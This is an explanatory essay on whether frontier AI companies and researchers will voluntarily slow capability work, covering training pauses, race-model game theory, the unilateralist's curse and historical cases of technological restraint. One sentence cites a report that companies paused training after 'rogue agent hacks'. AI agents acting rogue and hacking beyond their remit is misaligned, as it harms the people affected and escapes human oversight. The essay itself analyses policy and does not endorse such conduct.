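# Whether AI researchers will voluntarily slow capability work, and what drives or blocks such restraint

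## What slowing capability work means and who can do it

Capability work is research and engineering to make AI models more capable, as distinct from work on making them safer or understanding them. Voluntary restraint is a decision to forgo or delay capability work when no law requires it. Restraint matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability so far. Only a few companies build them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

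In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing automated AI development deliberately, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

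People in this debate use the terms "pause", "moratorium" and "pacing" loosely. A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as one training run, while all other capability work may continue. A moratorium is an agreement across a whole field to stop a defined kind of work. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but also announces that Anthropic had put off a major training run by at least six weeks. These positions are compatible because companies develop models in stages and can hold back at one stage while continuing work at the others.

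### How a frontier model comes about

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers a huge body of text and code, and a cluster of chips adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, as well as it can. This can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Amodei explained in an interview that The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods only harness what this stage has produced. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he tracks pretraining by its loss, the average surprise of the model at text it has not seen:

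loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. OpenAI puts its 2023 model, GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91 and expects new abilities as its models reach 0.68 to 0.7, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the logarithms are natural ones, this means the typical probability given to the right next token rises from about 40% to about 50%. Despite this seemingly small change, OpenAI says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below a loss of 0.8.

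Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The developer gives the pretrained model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards the ones that score well. In January 2025, Amodei illustrated the two stages with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 was purely pretrained, and R1, released within weeks, added RL. Spending on RL was then so low that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains.

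The company, and sometimes outside auditors, then test the new model, and staff use it for their own research. Release to customers comes last and can be much later. A commenter on the forum thread *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimated that GPT-4 was released about seven months after pretraining ended. The stages of successive models also overlap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

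A developer can hold back at any of these points, but the effects differ a good deal. One that holds back only on pretraining can still improve its models through RL, which has at times produced most of the gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. If he is right, most of those gains would still have been possible under a 2023 promise to pretrain nothing better than GPT-4.

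Outsiders are most likely to overlook how companies use their models internally. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. A company that keeps a model from the public while its own researchers use it every day may therefore be slowing very little. For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

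Even a strict pause would not stop all capability work. The same group considers a rule that would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would rule out frontier training. It expects that companies might still stockpile training data beforehand, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

### Five acts of restraint

| Act | Who decides | What carries on |
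|---|---|---|
| A researcher declines or leaves a job | The researcher | The employer's whole programme, perhaps with a replacement |
| A team withholds a paper | The authors and their managers | The team's own use of the finding |
| A company withholds a model | Its chief executive and senior staff | Training, and use inside the company |
| A company delays or stops training | The same people, who also control the chips | Other runs, smaller experiments, sales |
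| A company promises to stop under stated conditions | Its leadership, which usually also judges whether the conditions hold | Everything, until the conditions hold |

The first way to slow capability work is to decline to work in the field, which needs nobody's permission. Amodei writes that he faced "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He stayed because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. A researcher who leaves or never joins removes one person's labour from the field, and how much that slows an employer depends on how hard the person is to replace.

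Withholding a finding mostly slows other people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted a majority of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Either reason alone would have produced the same redactions, so outsiders can learn little from them about which reason mattered.

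When a company withholds a model, it is often staff who raise the concern and the chief executive who decides. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He delayed the launch for further tests, and after nearly a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months.

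Stopping training intervenes at an earlier stage of development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026.

How much a company's promise restrains capability work depends on whether it covers development or only deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, so training may continue without them. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, so only that threshold could oblige OpenAI to stop building a model.

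### Alone, if others do, or together

Restraint also differs in how it depends on rivals. It is unilateral if an actor holds back regardless of what others do, conditional if the actor holds back only when others do too, and coordinated if several actors hold back under a joint agreement.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of unilateral restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company that is ahead can use its lead to spend extra time on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. The first option lasts only as long as the lead, and Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second has no such limit, but those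 still in the race continue to create the danger.

Anthropic's appeal of June 2026, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), is conditional. According to an analysis from Fudan University, it offers to suspend work only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries do the same and somebody can verify it. Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 aims at coordination. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Common limits are harder to arrange than a conditional offer, which a company can announce by itself, because they need an agreed text and a measure that works across companies. Perplexity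 does not yet work well for this because developers test on different data.

A promise to slow capability work can include conditions about danger and conditions about rivals, which are easy to confuse. A threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" level concerns what the model can do. One has to read the promise's clauses to find out whether it also depends on competitors.

### Why safety work and capability work overlap

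Slowing capability work requires telling it apart from other work, which is often hard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Giving low scores to instructions for making a poison teaches the model to refuse, which is safety work, while giving high scores to answers that do what the user asked makes the model far more useful, which is capability work. Both use the same procedure and staff, and often the same data. A company that gave up the method to slow down would therefore have a less controllable model, and expanding it for safety would probably also improve the product.

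The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share for capability research would then pay for work that also benefited its competitors. The group would start the share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the scheme worked. It concedes that the publication requirement could make the safety research less relevant, because companies would keep their best production code out of it.

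Stopping everything would avoid the sorting problem, but Carlsmith thinks it would usually defeat the purpose of buying time, which is mainly to do safety research on actual AI systems. He grants that someone who expects such research to fail, or to advance capabilities, could reasonably prefer stopping everything.

Companies decide for themselves what counts as capability work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, with safety and security work exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company alone decides which work is exempt. That seems right,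 but any exemption for safety work would raise the same problem until someone outside the company could inspect it.

### How to tell whether a slowdown happened

Slowing capability work means making a capability arrive later than it otherwise would have. The size of the slowdown is the difference between the date it arrives and the date it would have arrived without the slowdown. Nobody can observe the latter date, so analysts have to estimate it, usually from an earlier trend.

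METR's work at Anthropic shows how uncertain such estimates are. Its main estimate was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Released models alone give an even poorer picture. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a steady pace looks defensible on public models alone, but not once unreleased models are included.

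So fast progress does not show that nobody held back. OpenAI's pretraining loss improved steeply in 2026, a year in which it also paused some training, and it might have improved faster without the pauses. Slow progress, equally, does not show restraint. Several other things produce it:

- Shortage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth in training simply because bigger projects take longer to build and investors prefer to commit money in steps.
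- Disappointing results. Companies reportedly cooled on ever larger pretraining runs when the returns fell short, and the weak reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to the doubts, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts.
- Ordinary delay. Anthropic had slated a model with the name Opus 3.5 for 2024, and late that year Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point". He offered no safety reason.

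A delay counts as restraint only if the company could have gone ahead and would have done so had it not wanted to reduce harm. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for the run it postponed or will see the day the run begins.

### A six-week delay, worked through

Suppose a company that releases one major model a year plans 16 weeks of pretraining, 12 of reinforcement learning and 8 of testing, so the model comes out in week 36. If pretraining starts six weeks late and every stage takes as long as planned, the release moves to week 42.

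If the RL team uses the wait to prepare better training tasks, which saves two weeks later, and new chips cut a week from pretraining, release falls in week 39 and half the delay is gone. The model may also be better than the one originally planned, because researchers kept running small experiments and found improvements before the big run began. Amodei concedes something like this about Anthropic's own delay. According to a footnote reported in Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

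The effect of a delay also depends on what happens to later models. If the next model keeps its original date, the company is back on schedule. If all later dates move too, the company stays up to six weeks behind its original plan permanently but improves as fast as before. The pace falls only if every generation takes six weeks longer, and going from 52 weeks to 58 slows it by about 10%. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a pause, so that powerful AI arrives later but the last and most dangerous stretch goes by faster.

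Faster work can also outweigh a pause. A company that doubles its pace and then stops work for six weeks of the year still makes 92 weeks' worth of progress at its old rate (46 × 2). And if a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime, the pause may not delay the field's frontier at all.

A claim that AI researchers will or will not slow down can be tested against cases like these only if it specifies who would slow what, by how much and for how long, and who would bear the losses.

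## The case that competition defeats voluntary restraint

AI development might speed up even if everyone building frontier models wanted it to slow down. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, staff and influence, while its rivals continue to create most of the danger. It may therefore race even if it wishes that nobody would. If so, what AI researchers say they want is a poor guide to what their companies will do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.

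Amodei, who was running a frontier company, also made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calling the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost follows from having enough data and computing power. He wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Even if every company in the democracies agreed to stop, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop. He allowed for only a slight moderation, in which democracies deny their adversaries chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

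Amodei called voluntary safety measures "a no-brainer" and expected that governments would also have to bind unwilling companies to some extent. His September call for a slowdown is hard to reconcile with what he had written in January about slowing down, though he still rejects a full halt.

Competition may also favour the least careful developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. Game theory shows how this pressure can affect careful developers too.

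### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first transformative AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
3. Precautions cost speed. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
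4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The quantity *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, and a firm that expects a rival's success to ruin it has high enmity even if the two chief executives like each other.

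Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the other team can do one of two things:

- It can stand aside. The leader wins, and the laggard expects (1 − *e*) × *s*.
- It can overtake. To get the higher score it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − Δ.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore settles on

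*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

More caution would give the laggard a chance to overtake, while less would add danger without benefiting the leader, who is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

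With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Suppose the leader in the 0.5 case chooses a more careful safety level of 0.6. The laggard expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, but almost 0.4 if it cuts its safety level to just under 0.4 and wins, so it overtakes. The leader now expects only about 0.2 (half of 0.4), when it could have had 0.4 by being less careful.

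Both teams end up worse off as a result. If the leader took every precaution and the laggard stood aside, their payoffs would be 1 and 0.5, but in equilibrium they are 0.4 and 0.2. Neither team is reckless or mistaken about the danger. They fail to reach the better outcome because the laggard cannot credibly promise to stay behind.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give these figures for μ = 2, where the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the full cost of precautions:

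| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk here mainly because they shrink the typical lead. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1). With μ = 2, that is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Extra teams don't raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The main result is consistent with a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which fragmentation shifts an industry's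 fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Disaster is always least likely when teams do not know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

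The 2013 paper placed real AI research close to the case of total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Frontier companies now test every new model against their rivals' models and publish many of the scores, which probably puts them nearer the bottom row of the table, at least for released models.

How a large lead affects the race also depends on enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, concludes that a laggard facing a moderately adversarial rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard has little to lose.

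*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the view that competition defeats voluntary restraint. It links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round. These findings are suggestive at best, because they came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised game in which risky choices endangered only the player who made them.

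### Where the assumptions give way

The model makes the outcome depend entirely on score, so the smallest advantage wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version the chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, and as *m* approaches zero both sides choose full safety. Luck also changes the finding on information. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that.

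AI might be a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where developers know how effort turns into results, such as when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Amodei's claim that the recipe is simple implies that AI roughly fits this description, and if he is right, the original model is roughly correct.

Secrecy can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Soviet leaders who exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI company that can only guess at its rival's unreleased models could make the same mistake.

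The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter is also doubtful, because several companies now train and test dangerous models at the same time. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the risk too, each side gets less benefit from its own precautions and takes fewer of them.

The assumption of a single winner is perhaps the least realistic, since rival AI companies sell their models side by side. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the market over many rounds in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team earns nothing in a round if someone exposes it. Two safe teams each get half the market. An unsafe team that is twice as fast as its safe rival gets two thirds, so a one-in-four chance of exposure brings its expected share back to half. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and any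 prize for finishing first. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar check, since an unsafe team may suffer a setback and lose what it has gained.

Both mechanisms reward care, but they depend on the careless team suffering the consequences of its carelessness. They are more convincing for a data leak that drives away that team's customers than for a disaster that also harms the careful teams.

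Not all safety work slows development, either. Training on human feedback made models both safer and more useful, so companies have good reason to do that kind of work during a race. This is a fair objection to the model as an account of safety in general, but a much weaker one to the claim about restraint, because delaying a training run slows development by definition. Racing may even reduce the kind of safety work that doesn't slow development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that hurried development leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when the next level arrives.

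Finally, the teams in the original model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-maximising firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back without government intervention. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

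One of their conditions shows what "high" means here. Suppose that going at full speed together raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety would reduce that growth to 10%. Both firms are then better off slowing down together if the effective risk of disaster exceeds 10% a year. Even then, they can remain stuck in a race, because a firm that slows down alone loses profit to the other.

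In some models of competition, restraint survives even between firms that care only about money. Competition defeats restraint most reliably when firms believe the danger is small. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can react.

### When one developer is enough

Restraint can fail even if nobody cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery, and does so only if they judge that it would do more good than harm, but they make honest errors in judging this. If the act is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to do it, and the others can't prevent it by holding back.

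If each of *N* independent actors has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. The same calculation applies to a pause that works only if everyone keeps to it. If ten companies are each 90% likely to keep to the pause, at least one will probably break it.

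The 65% figure depends heavily on *N*. With three actors the chance is 27%, and only a few companies can currently afford to train a frontier model. The figure also depends on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers and learn of the same incidents, so they will often be wrong together. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance would stay at 10%. For ten such actors, 65% is best read as an upper limit, unless one company's decision to go ahead makes the others more likely to follow.

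Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share information, defer to a group decision or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, two actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54, and four actors only if they estimate it to be above 1. The actors don't have to communicate for this to work, but they must all recognise the situation and share the goal. A company that is also racing for profit has another reason to go ahead, which the rule does not address.

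*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history does not clearly support its advice against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong, and many people are glad that he did. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to defend acting alone. The defence seems weaker when a step cannot be undone, because one bad decision could outweigh many good ones.

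### Whether quitting changes anything

A researcher who thinks capability work is dangerous may still stay in the job, reasoning that someone else would do it anyway (the replaceability argument). If the employer quickly hires an equally good successor, the next model arrives at about the same time, and the person who left has given up a salary and influence inside the company. The effect of quitting is the difference between the leaver's work and the successor's.

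That difference can be substantial. Suppose the employer needs three months to fill the post and the new hire is 80% as productive as the leaver. Over two years, the employer loses those three months and a fifth of the other 21, or about seven months of work. That is 30% of what the leaver would have done. If qualified people are scarce, the new hire has probably left similar work at another AI company, so the field as a whole loses nearly all of the leaver's labour. If the leaver joins a competitor, the field loses none of it.

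The argument is therefore strongest for skills that many engineers have, and weakest for the few people who know how to manage a very large training run. It also weakens when people leave together, because an employer can replace one specialist from a small pool much more easily than twenty. AI assistance could strengthen the argument by taking over some of a departing researcher's work, or weaken it by letting each remaining expert direct far more work, which would make the best ones harder to lose.

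A better reason to stay may be that if the most worried researchers quit first, colleagues who worry less will make the decisions. How much this matters depends on how much influence worried staff have over those decisions.

The same reasoning applies to a whole company, and here Amodei's word "nearly" matters. If the leader is only a few months ahead, as he estimates, its withdrawal might delay the frontier by no more than that. But it would also change the race among the remaining companies. In a race with public information and enmity of 0.5, three teams might have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. The lead is then 0.1, so the winner's safety level is 0.2. If the top team withdraws, the lead becomes 0.3 and the safety level rises to 0.6. If the capabilities are instead 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, the top team's withdrawal leaves two close rivals, and the safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

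## The case that scientists and companies can hold back

Many people who fear advanced AI have treated slowing it down as hopeless. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found this odd because the same people had spent years on the ambitious goal of designing a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop.

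Grace observed that societies often slow or abandon valuable technologies. She argued that whether AI developers are in a race depends on what they expect to win or lose, and that a developer who expects disaster has no selfish reason to finish first. She also thought AI could be slowed without a world government, because small changes in what researchers work on, what funders pay for and what colleagues admire can add up. She was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be a good idea. She mainly wanted people to stop dismissing them all.

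### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Grace's examples include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and medical research. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

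Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. He is replying to Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, which takes the opposite view in a post called "The future of AI is already written".

Penicillin shows that progress can be slow, but not that anyone held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test: somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. The group has investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises:

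| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
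| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers deliberately | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for speed |

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a longer list of about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need further investigation. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For example, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt technologies are easy to forget and observers later assume they would never have worked.

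However, his list includes cases that have little to do with restraint. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Lack of demand explains that decision better than restraint does, since DARPA seems to have wanted other kinds of computing more.

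### Geoengineering and nuclear power

The most discussed form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the eventual benefit to the world. Yet until 2006 the subject was taboo among climate scientists, who published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who was influential in the field, published one, and by 2009 more than 50 were appearing each year.

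Outdoor experiments have been much harder to start. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release small amounts of material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. It would have been the first outdoor experiment with this method, according to Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* In 2021 the team wanted to test its equipment in Kiruna, Sweden, but environmental and Indigenous groups objected, as Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* recounts. The Keutsch Group, which ran the project, supported its advisory committee's recommendation to suspend the flights until the Swedish public had been consulted. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team suspended work in August 2023 and that its leader, Frank Keutsch, later gave up the experiment, saying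 it was time to focus on other research.

Restraint explains the lack of experiments better than weak demand does, because the Harvard team wanted to go ahead and had a site. But much of the pressure to hold back came from outside the team. Weak demand does more to explain why countries have not used the technology. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year by acting alone. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds that governments can wait because the method works within months or years and warming is not yet very costly.

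The taboo on geoengineering lasted for decades, but mostly while few people badly wanted the technology. Restraint is weakening as demand grows. Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that the start-up wants governments as customers. It planned outdoor tests from April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). In October more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberately altering the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) notes that only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of such research.

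Restraint helped cause the lack of demand for nuclear power. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as countries built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs, and according to Korzekwa, US safety oversight eventually made plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer new plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive in many places. Most of this restraint came from voters and regulators, so it is weak evidence that an industry will restrain itself. Korzekwa is also unsure whether limiting the use of AI would slow its development in the same way, because companies may be able to build dangerous systems without deploying them widely.

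### Whether AI is too valuable to resist

AI offers far more money and military power than most of these technologies did. Korzekwa says "the biggest reason for doubt" about his cases is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but whoever paid for it could not charge everyone who benefited. Having vaccines earlier in the pandemic would have saved many lives, but might not have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more. The actual financial incentive could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

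Maas also notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, whereas several AI companies are competing and can sell each model while they build the next.

Maas's military examples only partly answer the objection. The United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, but it had thousands of smaller nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. The countries that abandoned their nuclear programmes gave up much more, which makes them the best evidence on Maas's list that states sometimes forgo real military power.

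Restraint may also work without everyone taking part. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. If expertise in frontier AI is similarly concentrated, restraint by a few companies could delay the most capable models everywhere, at least until others caught up.

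Korzekwa also warns that as much restraint as nuclear power has seen might not be enough for AI. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so building fewer reduces the danger, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

### Why a race depends on beliefs

Grace's reply to the objection about value is that a prize is only tempting to someone who expects to survive winning it. She illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a technology. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other, unless there is a disaster, in which case both lose ten units. The payoffs to one player are:

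| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

The pattern is the same as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With these payoffs, the players should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those values, each does best by matching the other's choice.

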